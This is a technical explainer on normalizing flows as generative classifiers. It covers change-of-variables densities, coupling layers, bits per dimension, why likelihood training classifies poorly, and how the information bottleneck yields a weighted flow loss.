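# Normalizing flows as generative classifiers, and training them with the information bottleneck

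## What is a generative classifier, and how does a normalizing flow become one?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. Almost every classifier in practical use is discriminative, meaning that a network takes the pixels and outputs p(class | image), the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead models p(image | class), which is how probable the picture would be among pictures of cats, for example, or of trucks. It then picks the class that makes the picture most probable.

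Modelling whole images is much harder than telling cats from trucks, and many image models can only approximate the probability of a given picture. A normalizing flow, which computes it exactly, is an invertible neural network that maps images to a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) traces the use of flows for classification back to 2010, but deep flows did badly at it. In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) blamed the training objective and replaced it with the information bottleneck, which comes from information theory. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) describes how much the same team then moved from thumbnail-sized test images to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs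 in a thousand classes. The appeal of this approach is that the classifier can also signal when a picture is unlike anything in its training data.

### Bayes' rule for images

Bayes' rule turns the generative quantity into the one that a user wants:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

Here p(class) is the prior, meaning how common the class is, and p(image) is the sum of p(image | class) × p(class) over all classes. Since p(image) is the same for every class, it doesn't affect which class is most probable given the image. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest likelihood, p(image | class).

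Picking a label, then, doesn't require p(image), and a discriminative classifier never computes it. This loses information in ambiguous cases. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs returns 50% for each. The photograph might show a blurry animal that could be either, or a circuit board that resembles neither, since the two probabilities have to sum to 1 whatever the image shows. The discriminative output is identical in both cases. In an ideal generative classifier, both likelihoods would be high for the blurry animal and tiny for the circuit board, because likelihoods don't have to sum to 1 across classes. Mackowiak and colleagues give this as a basic reason to call the outputs of a generative classifier more informative. Whether a real network's likelihoods are accurate enough to separate the two cases is a contested empirical question.

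Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, challenged a common view, which they trace to Vladimir Vapnik, that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than model p(image | class) first. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the input features as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. But it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features to get close to its lowest error, whereas naive Bayes, under some conditions, gets close to its own lowest error with a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Across 15 datasets, Ng and Jordan mostly saw the predicted pattern, with naive Bayes ahead on little data and logistic regression catching up with more. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on “On Discriminative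 vs. Generative Classifiers”*, questioned this pattern on the basis of further experiments and simulations. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, returned to the comparison for simple classifiers on top of large pretrained networks.

### How a flow computes a density

An image x is a list of D pixel values, and the flow f maps it to an output z = f(x). The space of all z is called the latent space. It also has D dimensions because f must be invertible, meaning that every z corresponds to exactly one x. Invertibility rules out standard components such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values and drops the others.

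One chooses a simple density for z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p(z) × |det J|, with z = f(x)

or, in logarithms, log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|. J is the Jacobian, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small region around x.

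A one-dimensional example shows why the factor is needed. Let z = f(x) = 3x. An interval of width 0.1 around x maps to an interval of width 0.3 around z. Both intervals must hold the same probability, and the one around x is a third as wide, so the density there is three times as high. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation in D dimensions, with volumes in place of widths. It also explains that running data through the inverse of the generating process "normalizes" it into the prescribed density, and that "flow" refers to the path samples take through a series of such transformations.

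Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network to raise log p(x) on the training images. For a standard Gaussian, log p(z) is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so the first term increases as the network places images closer to the origin. This term alone would be a useless target, since the network could shrink all images towards a single point. The second term, log |det J|, prevents this because it falls without limit as the images shrink. The network can instead contract regions where images are rare and expand regions where they are common.

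Papamakarios and colleagues show that a flow can in principle turn a simple density into any density that is positive everywhere and has smooth conditional distributions. But the determinant is hard to compute. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3072, and computing the determinant of a general 3072 × 3072 matrix at every training step is impractical.

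### One coupling block

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, get round this with a building block whose determinant is almost free. Their affine coupling layer splits the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It copies the first part and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The functions s (scale) and t (translation) are ordinary neural networks, and the multiplication runs element by element. To invert the block, note that y₁ is x₁. So one can feed y₁ to the same two networks, get the same scale and shift, and undo them:

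x₁ = y₁

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) × exp(−s(y₁))

Nobody has to invert s or t, which can therefore be as complicated as one likes. As for the Jacobian, y₁ does not depend on x₂ at all, so one corner of the matrix is zero and the matrix is triangular. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. These are 1 for the copied part and exp(s) for the other, which gives

log |det J| = sum of the entries of s(x₁)

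For example, if two pixels have values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the networks return s(1) = log 2 and t(1) = 1, the block outputs y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Inverting the block recovers x₂ = (7 − 1) / 2 = 3. The log-determinant is log 2, about 0.69, so the block doubles areas around this point.

A single block leaves half the input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues stack many blocks and alternate which half changes, first in a checkerboard pattern over the pixels and then by channels. The determinants of stacked blocks multiply, so their logarithms add, and one pass through the network computes both z and log |det J|. Ardizzone and colleagues build their classifier from the same blocks with later refinements.

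### Noise on the pixels, and bits per dimension

Pixels take integer values from 0 to 255, whereas a density describes continuous quantities. A continuous model could therefore put a very narrow spike on each of the 256 values, and the narrower the spike, the higher the density at its tip. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that this can make likelihoods arbitrarily high, even on test images.

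The usual fix is dequantization, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before the image enters the flow. The data then fill the gaps between the integers, so the model no longer gains by placing density spikes on them. Theis and colleagues also show that the average log-density on noisy images is a pessimistic estimate of how well the model fits the original images. Let Q(x) be the total probability that the continuous model puts on the unit cube above the discrete image x. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average log-density on noisy images is at most the average of log Q(x).

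How pessimistic the estimate is depends on the noise. With uniform noise, the model scores best by spreading its density evenly over each little cube, which *Flow++* (2019) calls an unnatural task for a smooth neural network. *Flow++* therefore trains a second model to learn what noise to add to each image. Ardizzone and colleagues instead use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, keeping it to at most about a quarter of the gap between pixel values. Their method also needs the noise because the information-bottleneck loss would be undefined without it.

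Log-densities of whole images are large and awkward numbers, so the field reports bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

averaged over test images, with pixel values on the 0–255 scale. (If the software rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1, one adds 8.) Lower is better. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reads the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. A model that treats all 256 values as equally likely scores 8, so anything above 8 is worse than no model.

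*Closing the Dequantization Gap* (2020) lists CIFAR-10 scores of 3.49 bits per dimension for Real NVP and 3.35 for its successor Glow. Flow++ scores 3.29 with uniform noise and 3.08 with learned noise. PixelCNN++, which is autoregressive (it predicts the pixels one after another), reaches 2.92. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to 307 bits over 3072 dimensions, a factor of 2³⁰⁷ in the probability of an average image.

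Some of the difference in scores between model families comes from how they treat pixels. *PixelCNN++* (2017) reports that replacing its model's discrete likelihood with uniform noise changed the score from 2.92 to 3.11.

Bits per dimension also doesn't measure how good the generated pictures look. Theis and colleagues imagine a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%, so nearly all its samples are noise. Yet its log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, or 4.61 natural-log units, which on CIFAR-10 is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Its class predictions hardly change either, because the excellent model accounts for practically all of the probability of any real photograph.

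### One Gaussian per class

The flow described so far doesn't use labels. To classify, it needs p(x | class), and the simplest way to get it is to keep the same network and change the latent distribution. Each class y gets its own Gaussian with unit variance and mean μ_y, replacing the single Gaussian at the origin. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, used such a mixture for problems in which only some of the images have labels, drawing the means at random and keeping them fixed. Ardizzone and colleagues learn the means along with the network.

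Write N(z; μ_y) for the Gaussian of class y at the point z. The likelihood of an image under class y is

p(x | y) = N(f(x); μ_y) × |det J|

Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(y) N(f(x); μ_y) |det J| / Σₖ p(k) N(f(x); μₖ) |det J|

All classes share one network, so |det J| is the same number in every term, above and below the line, and it cancels. What remains is a comparison of distances in latent space: with equally common classes, the image goes to the nearest mean. The density of the image keeps the determinant:

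p(x) = |det J| × Σₖ p(k) N(f(x); μₖ)

If the latent points of two images match in their distance to each class mean, the images get the same class probabilities, but their densities differ by the ratio of their determinants. The determinant cancels from the class probabilities because all classes share one network. Izmailov and colleagues note that some earlier class-conditional flows feed the label into the coupling blocks. Each class then has its own determinant, which no longer cancels, and the classifier has to run the network once per class.

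A one-dimensional latent space is enough to show what the two outputs do. Suppose the cat class is centred at −2 and the dog class at +2, the two are equally common, and we ignore the determinant for now. Each Gaussian has a peak density of 0.399, and the log-odds in favour of dog are 4z.

| Latent point z | Density under cat | Density under dog | Probability of dog | Overall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
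| 2 | 0.00013 | 0.399 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 12 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 7.7 × 10⁻²³ | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻²³ |

The point at z = 2 sits on the dog mean, and the classifier is rightly confident. At 0 the classes tie, but the overall density is still about a quarter of its value at 2, so the input fits both classes moderately well. The point at 12 lies ten standard deviations from the nearest class and resembles nothing in the training data, but its class probability is even closer to 1 than that of the point at 2. Anyone who sees only p(class | image) would trust this prediction the most. The density shows that the input is unfamiliar, because it is smaller than at 2 by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Ardizzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the same three kinds of point: confident, uncertain and unfamiliar.

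In one dimension, the classes cannot tie at a point that both fit badly. With a second latent coordinate and means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), they can tie at (0, 12), which corresponds to the circuit board. The odds there are even, as they are at (0, 0), but the density is about 10³¹ times lower.

An image far out in latent space has low density under the Gaussian, but including the determinant may raise its density again through |det J|. Real flows assign some unfamiliar images a higher density than their own training data.

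When two classes are equally common, the boundary between them in latent space is a flat surface midway between their means. As long as the means stay far apart, little density lies near this boundary. Izmailov and colleagues count this as an advantage because it pushes the boundary in image space towards regions where images are rare.

### Scoring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one that does not come from the training distribution, such as a pencil sketch given to a classifier trained on photographs. The obvious detector computes log p(x) and flags any input that scores below a threshold. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) describe the usual way to choose the threshold, which is to set it on held-out normal images so that the share of false alarms stays tolerable.

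Any single threshold is an arbitrary choice, so researchers vary it over its whole range. At each setting, they record the share of outliers that the detector catches and the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. They plot the first share against the second to get the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the chance that the detector gives a random outlier a more suspicious score than a random normal input. Suppose three normal images have log-densities of −3, −2 and −1, and two outliers have −4 and −1.5. The outlier at −4 ranks below all three normal images, and the one at −1.5 ranks below only one. Four of the six pairs of an outlier and a normal image are therefore ordered correctly, which gives a ROC-AUC of 67%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value well below 50% means that the detector systematically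 scores outliers as more normal than the normal images.

### Hybrid models

A generative classifier is easy to confuse with a hybrid model, which also provides a class prediction and a density. A hybrid learns p(image) without regard to the label and classifies discriminatively from features that the two tasks share. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, built one from a flow. They put a linear classifier on top of z and trained the whole to maximise

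log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

where the weight λ compensates for the fact that an image has thousands of dimensions and a label has one. A single pass yields both terms. If p(x) falls below a threshold, which they propose to set slightly under the lowest value in the training set, the model rejects the input and returns equal probabilities for all classes.

Nalisnick and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of purely predictive models. But Izmailov and colleagues cite work by Chen and co-authors in which combining the two tasks made the model worse at both.

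The two designs are more similar than their names suggest. When the class Gaussians in the flow classifier are expanded, the ‖z‖² term drops out of the comparison, just as the determinant did. Each class then has a score that is linear in z, with weights μ_y, so p(y | x) has exactly the form of a linear classifier on the flow's features. It is also a naive Bayes classifier, as Ardizzone and colleagues observe, because with unit variance the latent coordinates are independent within each class. The two designs therefore correspond to the pair of methods Ng and Jordan compared, logistic regression and naive Bayes, but inside a deep network. In the hybrid model, the weights are free parameters, and the latent density is a single distribution with no class structure. The generative classifier uses the same means to set both the class boundaries and the density, so moving a boundary changes which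 images count as probable.

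## Why do flows trained by maximum likelihood classify poorly?

The obvious way to train a flow with one Gaussian per class is class-conditional maximum likelihood, which only raises log p(image | correct class) on the training images. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 and got 56.8% test accuracy. Keeping the class Gaussians and adding a classification term to the loss raised accuracy to 83.2%. Much of the fault therefore lies in the objective, since the flow could separate the classes far better than it did under maximum likelihood.

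### What a label is worth in bits

The negative log-likelihood of an image x together with its label y splits into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

Class-conditional training uses log p(x | y) instead of log p(x, y), but the two differ only by log p(y), which depends on how common the class is and not on the network.

A model that ignores the labels and gives each of C classes probability 1/C has a label term of log C. For CIFAR-10 this is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The image term is roughly 10,750 bits, from 3,072 pixel values at about 3.5 bits each. Predicting the labels perfectly could therefore lower the total by at most 0.03%. This is 0.001 bits per dimension, which is lost in rounding because papers usually report two decimals. Even with a thousand classes, the saving would be at most 10 bits.

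Fetaya and colleagues also explain this in terms of compression. If the receiver of a compressed image already knows its label, the sender saves at most log C bits, however important those bits are to a user. They use this argument to explain why class-conditional models in earlier work had likelihoods no better than those of unconditional models, and sometimes slightly worse, despite the extra information.

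The label term also penalises errors unevenly. Ignoring the label adds only log C to the loss, whereas a confident wrong answer can add any amount, so a model that learns the classes imperfectly may score worse than one that never learns them. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that this pushes the classes together. They replaced the Gaussians with Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which penalise distant points less, but saw no significant difference. This suggests that the uneven penalty matters less than the small size of the label term, though it is only one negative result.

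This argument predates deep flows. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) split the likelihood in the same way for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of the dependencies between variables. When there are many attributes, their term outweighs the term for the class, so a large error in predicting the class may barely affect the score. In the paper's experiments, networks learned this way clearly beat naive Bayes on some data sets but lost to it on others, even though naive Bayes makes cruder assumptions. *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood* (Grossman and Domingos) likewise attributed poor classification to a mismatch between the likelihood objective and the goal of classification.

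### Making the label count

If the label term is too small, one can enlarge it. The reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues is

loss = −log p(x | y) / D − log p(y | x)

where D is the number of pixel values. Dividing the image term by D amounts to multiplying the weight on the label by about 3,072. In the plain loss, learning the labels perfectly is worth as much as an improvement of 0.001 bits per dimension. In the reweighted loss it is worth as much as 3.3 bits per dimension, which is nearly the whole score of a good flow.

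Another latent distribution that has been tried, the split prior, divides the latent vector z into a small part z_s and a large remainder z_n. Only z_s has to separate the classes. For each class, its Gaussian is centered on a vector with a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else. The Gaussian for z_n depends on the class and on z_s, and z_n can describe pose, background and texture. The split prior makes use of the weakness of maximum likelihood, which is that a few dimensions barely affect the density. Training can therefore put a heavy classification loss on z_s and leave z_n to model the image.

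| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The flow in all three rows is a version of Glow. Fetaya and colleagues padded the images with extra channels of noise, so the bits per dimension can be compared with one another, but only roughly with published scores.

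On handwritten digits (MNIST), the split prior gets the best accuracy and worsens density estimation only a third as much as reweighting does. On CIFAR-10, the two methods perform almost equally. The reweighted loss adds 0.07 bits per dimension there, or about 215 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. This is about 65 times the most that knowing the label could save, so training for likelihood alone would never favor this trade of density for accuracy.

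Other generative models trained by maximum likelihood can also classify poorly. Fetaya and colleagues trained a class-conditional version of the autoregressive PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and got 25.48% accuracy with plain likelihood. Giving the label term a weight of 1,000 raised accuracy to 85.78% but worsened the density score from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

### Why a wrong label doesn't look unusual

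Even a flow that classifies well may give an image only a slightly lower likelihood under a wrong label than under the correct one. Fetaya and colleagues computed the likelihood of each test image under its correct class and under the most likely wrong class. The gap between the two was much smaller than the ordinary variation in likelihood from image to image, so wrongly labelled pairs, such as a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", did not stand out as outliers.

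The size of the log-odds explains this. For the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, its log-likelihood only needs to exceed every other by

log C + log((1 − δ) / δ)

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this is about 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give it as about 6, using base-10 logarithms.) A lead of 20 bits gives the leading class a probability of 99.999%, yet it is less than 0.007 bits per dimension. Their CIFAR-10 models average about 3.5 bits per dimension, and more than a fifth of the ordinary test images score worse than 4. Those images are correctly labelled, but they are some 1,400 bits or more less probable than the average one.

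A wrong label would show up against such variation only if it made a difference of hundreds of bits, which would require the classifier to give odds of 2 to the power of several hundred in favour of the right class. Such odds are unjustified for a model that mislabels one test image in six.

Classification still works because it compares classes for a single image, so the determinant cancels and a difference of a few bits in log-likelihood is enough to decide the class. Outlier detection compares different images, for which the determinant does not cancel.

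### Wouldn't a perfect density classify perfectly?

Izmailov and colleagues argue in favour of generative classifiers that, with a perfect model of p(x | y), Bayes' rule gives the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. A flow can in principle represent almost any smooth density, so the mathematics of flows does not rule out such a model.

A model must be very close to the true distribution before its density score guarantees a good classifier. Its distance from that distribution, measured in extra bits per image, splits into an image part and a label part just as the loss does, and neither part can be negative. If the total is a hundredth of a bit, the label part must be at least that small, so the classifier is nearly optimal. But if the total is 3.3 bits, the classifier could be giving all ten classes equal probability for every image. That total is only 0.001 bits per dimension,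 and published image models differ from one another by a hundred times as much. At the quality reached so far, a good density score doesn't guarantee anything about the labels.

A finite network also has to divide its capacity between the two parts, and training directs it to the part that contributes more of the loss. Lowering the image term by 1%, by modelling edges or colour gradients a little better, reduces the loss by over 100 bits, which is more than thirty times the reduction the label could provide.

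How much of an image can be irrelevant to its label is clear from a data set that Fetaya and colleagues built by pasting MNIST digits onto photographs from CIFAR-10. Under the reweighted loss, accuracy hardly moved, from 99% to 98%, but the density score went from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. Nearly all the added bits describe backgrounds. (Even a near-perfect density would not secure a classifier against deliberate attack, for which Fetaya and colleagues construct a counterexample.)

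Bishop and Lasserre (2007) explained this trade-off in *Generative or Discriminative?*, well before deep flows. They argue that if the data came from the model family, training the model to discriminate could only make it worse, so any gain from discriminative training must come from a mismatch between the model and the true data distribution.

Their example has two classes of points in the plane, each forming a horizontally elongated cloud. The model allows only circular Gaussians, so it cannot fit either cloud. Each class has 200 training points, two of them labelled. The purely generative fit, dominated by the density of all 400 points, puts the class boundary at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative fit uses only the four labelled points and misses the shape of the clouds. Accuracy was highest for fits between these two extremes, and the same held for photographs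 of eight kinds of object, with 40 labelled images and 360 unlabelled ones.

Earlier researchers had trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weight α on the discriminative log-likelihood and 1 − α on the generative one. Bishop and Lasserre objected that this sum is not the log-likelihood of any well-defined model. They proposed giving the model two sets of parameters, one for predicting the class and one for the density of the inputs, with a prior that links them. The model is generative when the prior forces the two sets to be equal and discriminative when it makes them independent. The reweighted flow loss is a weighted sum of the earlier, simpler kind, with α ≈ 0.9997 for CIFAR-10. The weight has to be this close to 1 just to offset the number of pixels.

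Modern flows still classify poorly when trained on likelihood alone. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well TARFlow, a flow built from transformer blocks, classifies ImageNet after such training. At 64 × 64 pixels it reached 39.97%, far above the 0.1% of random guessing but poor for a classifier. The accuracy of a second version, which works on compressed codes of 256 × 256 images, fell from 45.97% to 40.22% between 400,000 and 1 million training steps, even as its generated images improved. The 64 × 64 model showed no such decline, so the drop doesn't happen in every flow.

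Their accuracy figures are also approximate, because they started from an even blend of the classes and picked the one towards which the likelihood rose fastest, instead of computing the likelihood under all thousand classes. When they also trained the flow to match the internal features of a pretrained vision network, accuracy at 64 × 64 rose to 57.02% and image quality improved. The two goals therefore don't have to conflict, at least when the flow gets help from a network that already represents objects well.

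### An apparent exception

Plain likelihood training sometimes produces a decent classifier. Izmailov and colleagues used a flow called FlowGMM to study partly labelled data. When they gave it all the labels, it reached 88.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with no separate classification term in its loss. The plain flow of Fetaya and colleagues, which had the same kind of latent mixture but an older architecture, scored over 30 points lower.

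The positions of the class means probably account for much of the difference. Izmailov and colleagues draw their fixed class means at random from a standard Gaussian in all D dimensions, so any two lie about √(2D) apart, which is 78 standard deviations for CIFAR-10. A flow that ignored the labels would have to send the images of every class to the same region, and no region is close to all ten means. Even at the average of the means, the squared distance to each one is about 0.9 D. Compared with a flow that centers each class on its own mean, this lowers the Gaussian log-density by about 0.45 D nats, or roughly 2,000 bits per image (0.65 bits per dimension).

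The log C limit on the label term still holds here. But the points where all classes tie now have so little density that ignoring the label adds a penalty to the image term that is far too large to neglect. If the means can move, training can avoid this penalty by drawing them together. When Izmailov and colleagues tried learning the means on MNIST with few labels, the results changed little, so starting the means far apart may be enough in some cases.

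Widely spaced means also make the classifier overconfident, with almost every class probability close to 0 or 1. In a run with 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the label term averaged 2.98 on test images in natural-log units, which is worse than the 2.30 that comes from giving every class a probability of 10%. The average was this high because of the mistakes, which contributed about 28 units each if the correct predictions contributed almost nothing. Rescaling the variance of all the Gaussians by one common factor cut the average to 0.444 without changing which class was most probable.

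The image term also lets FlowGMM learn about the classes from unlabelled images. A labelled image enters the loss through p(x | y), and an unlabelled one through p(x), which sums over all classes. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 73.13%. Adding 46,000 unlabelled images raised it to 78.24%, and it reached 80.9% with a further loss term that encourages the flow to assign shifted or mirrored copies of an image to the same class. This fits Bishop and Lasserre's finding that modelling the inputs helps most when labels are scarce.

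The Π-Model, a semi-supervised method that uses an ordinary, non-invertible network, reached 87.64% from the same number of labels. Izmailov and colleagues don't consider the two results directly comparable, because they think Real NVP is much weaker for classification than networks that don't have to be invertible. This weakness comes from the architecture, so changing the loss does not remove it.

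## How can an information bottleneck apply to a network that discards nothing?

Ardizzone and colleagues reached a loss much like the reweighted one of Fetaya and colleagues, but they derived it from information theory. They started from the information bottleneck, an objective that rewards a representation for keeping information about the label and penalises it for keeping information about the input. This objective is an odd fit for a flow, because an invertible map keeps all the information in its input. To apply it anyway, they add a little noise to each image and measure information with the model's own densities.

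### The objective and its use in ordinary networks

The mutual information I(U, V) is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If p stands for the true probabilities, then

I(U, V) = average of log [p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v))]

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. If the class can always be determined from a representation, it contains all of the label's information, which is 3.3 bits for CIFAR-10.

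Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. For an image X, its label Y and a representation Z of the image, the objective is to minimise

I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. Suppose each photograph shows a cat or a dog (1 bit) in front of one of 32 backgrounds (5 bits), with all combinations equally likely. A representation that keeps both the animal and the background has I(X, Z) = 6 and I(Y, Z) = 1, so at β = 10 it scores −4. One that keeps only the animal scores 1 − 10 = −9, which is better. If β is below 1, the best representation keeps nothing at all and scores 0.

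Mutual information is hard to estimate for inputs as large as images. The variational information bottleneck (Alemi et al., 2017) therefore replaces both terms with bounds that a network can compute. One network maps each image to a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point, and draws z at random from it. A second network predicts the label from z. The average log-probability it gives the correct label, plus a constant, is a lower bound on I(Y, Z).

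To bound I(X, Z), one chooses a single reference distribution over z for all images. The bound is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each image's cloud from this reference, averaged over images. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data using a code designed for the wrong distribution. If every cloud matched the reference, z would contain no information about the image.

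This classifier is still discriminative. In *Exact Information Bottleneck with Invertible Neural Networks*, an early version of their paper, Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues (2020) note that it can't estimate p(x) because no term in the loss trains it to reconstruct the image. They also warn that Alemi and co-authors put the weight on I(X, Z), so a large weight in that formulation corresponds to a small β here.

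### Why I(X, Z) is infinite for a flow

The variational method encodes each image as a distribution over Z, and the noise in this encoding keeps I(X, Z) finite. A plain flow adds no noise, so z = f(x) determines x exactly, and I(X, Z) is infinite when x is continuous.

For example, let X be a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1, and let Z be X plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Their mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1, 6.6 for σ = 0.01 and 10.0 for σ = 0.001. Each further decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits, so the mutual information is infinite when there is no noise.

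Treating images as lists of integers instead, which have finite entropy, would not help, because I(X, Z) would then equal the entropy of the images for every invertible network. Minimising it would therefore not favour one network over another.

### From noise to a log-determinant

Ardizzone and colleagues add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every pixel value before the image enters the flow. Write X′ = X + ε for the noisy image and, from here on, Z = f(X′) for its latent vector. The flow still keeps all of X′, but Z now determines the clean image X only up to the noise, which makes the mutual information finite. As a difference of entropies, it is

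I(X, Z) = h(Z) − h(Z | X)

Here h(Z) is the average of −log p(z), and h(Z | X) is the average of −log p(z | x), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the clean image X is known.

Nobody knows the true density of images. The next step therefore puts the model's densities, written q, inside the logarithm, while the average still runs over real data. The result is the mutual cross-information:

CI(U, V) = average over real data of log [q(u, v) / (q(u) q(v))]

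For the image and its latent vector, this becomes

CI(X, Z) = h_q(Z) − h_q(Z | X)

where h_q(Z) is the average of −log q(z) and q(z) is the mixture of class Gaussians. In general, cross-information between two continuous variables needs three model densities, which could mean three separate flows. If the noise is small, one flow is enough.

Over distances as short as the noise, the flow is nearly linear, so f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε, where J is the Jacobian. For a known image x, the latent vector therefore has an approximately Gaussian distribution with centre f(x) and covariance σ²JJᵀ. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of 2πe times its covariance, which gives

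h_q(Z | X) ≈ average of log |det J| + D log σ + D log √(2πe)

The log-determinant in the ordinary flow loss comes from the change-of-variables formula. Here it also measures how much the flow spreads out the noise. In the one-dimensional flow z = 3x, noise of 0.001 on the input becomes noise of 0.003 in latent space, and its entropy rises by log 3. If the network amplifies the noise without spreading out the images as much, Z contains less information about the clean image.

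Putting the pieces together,

CI(X, Z) ≈ −average of [log q(z) + log |det J|] − D log σ − D log √(2πe)

For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.001, the term −D log σ is about 21,200, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This is the infinity of the noise-free flow. But it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training can drop it along with the other constant. What remains is

L_X = −average of [log q(z) + log |det J|] = −average of log q(x′)

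This is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a flow, with the class mixture in place of a single Gaussian, and it does not use the labels.

The label term needs no approximation, because the class Gaussians provide every density in it:

L_Y = CI(Y, Z) = average of log [q(z | y) / q(z)] = average of [log q(y | x′) − log p(y)]

Since log p(y) is fixed, raising L_Y means raising the log-posterior of the correct class. The full IB-INN loss is

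L = L_X − β L_Y

or, for a single image, −log q(x′) − β log q(y | x′) plus a constant. Multiplying the loss of Fetaya and colleagues by D and splitting its image term with Bayes' rule gives the same expression with β = D + 1. The information bottleneck therefore offers a new justification for weighting the label, and a dial for the weight, but the form of the loss was not new.

### What the three propositions guarantee

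Proposition 1 concerns replacing mutual information with cross-information. If the family of model densities is rich enough, some member brings the cross-information arbitrarily close to the mutual information, and the two are equal when the model's densities match the true ones. The early version also covers finite samples, for coupling flows on bounded inputs that have a density. The proposition shows that a good model exists, but not that training will find it. One reviewer of the paper by Ardizzone and colleagues called the proposition trivial as written.

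For an imperfect model, cross-information can err in either direction:

CI(U, V) = I(U, V) + KL(U) + KL(V) − KL(U, V)

where each KL is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, for U alone, V alone and the pair. A poor model of the pair lowers the result, and a poor model of either variable alone raises it.

By Proposition 2, the image term CI(X, Z) is never smaller than I(X, Z) when Z is an invertible function of the image plus independent Gaussian noise. The two are equal only if the model's density of images is correct. Minimising CI(X, Z) therefore lowers an upper bound on I(X, Z).

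Training maximises the label term, so the term needs a lower bound. A reviewer doubted that one existed but withdrew the objection after the rebuttal. If the model uses the true class frequencies, L_Y is the same lower bound that Alemi and co-authors use. Ardizzone and colleagues found that the model can learn these frequencies during training, but only if L_X alone adjusts them. Otherwise training could inflate L_Y by driving the probability of one class to 1 and the rest to 0.

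In practice, L_X is computed on a finite number of noisy images. By Proposition 3, with enough images and little enough noise, this value is very likely to lie within any chosen tolerance of CI(X, Z), apart from the known constant. The same holds for its gradients, which training follows. The proof assumes that images and weights stay within bounded sets, and that the network and its Jacobian are continuous and bounded. Coupling blocks with bounded scale factors meet these conditions. A reviewer objected that such assumptions belonged in the proposition itself, since invertible maps in general can be far less smooth.

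### What happens at β = 1

If β = 1, the loss for one image is

−log q(x) − log q(y | x) + log p(y) = −log [q(x) q(y | x) / p(y)] = −log q(x | y)

by Bayes' rule (leaving out the mark for noise). This is class-conditional maximum likelihood.

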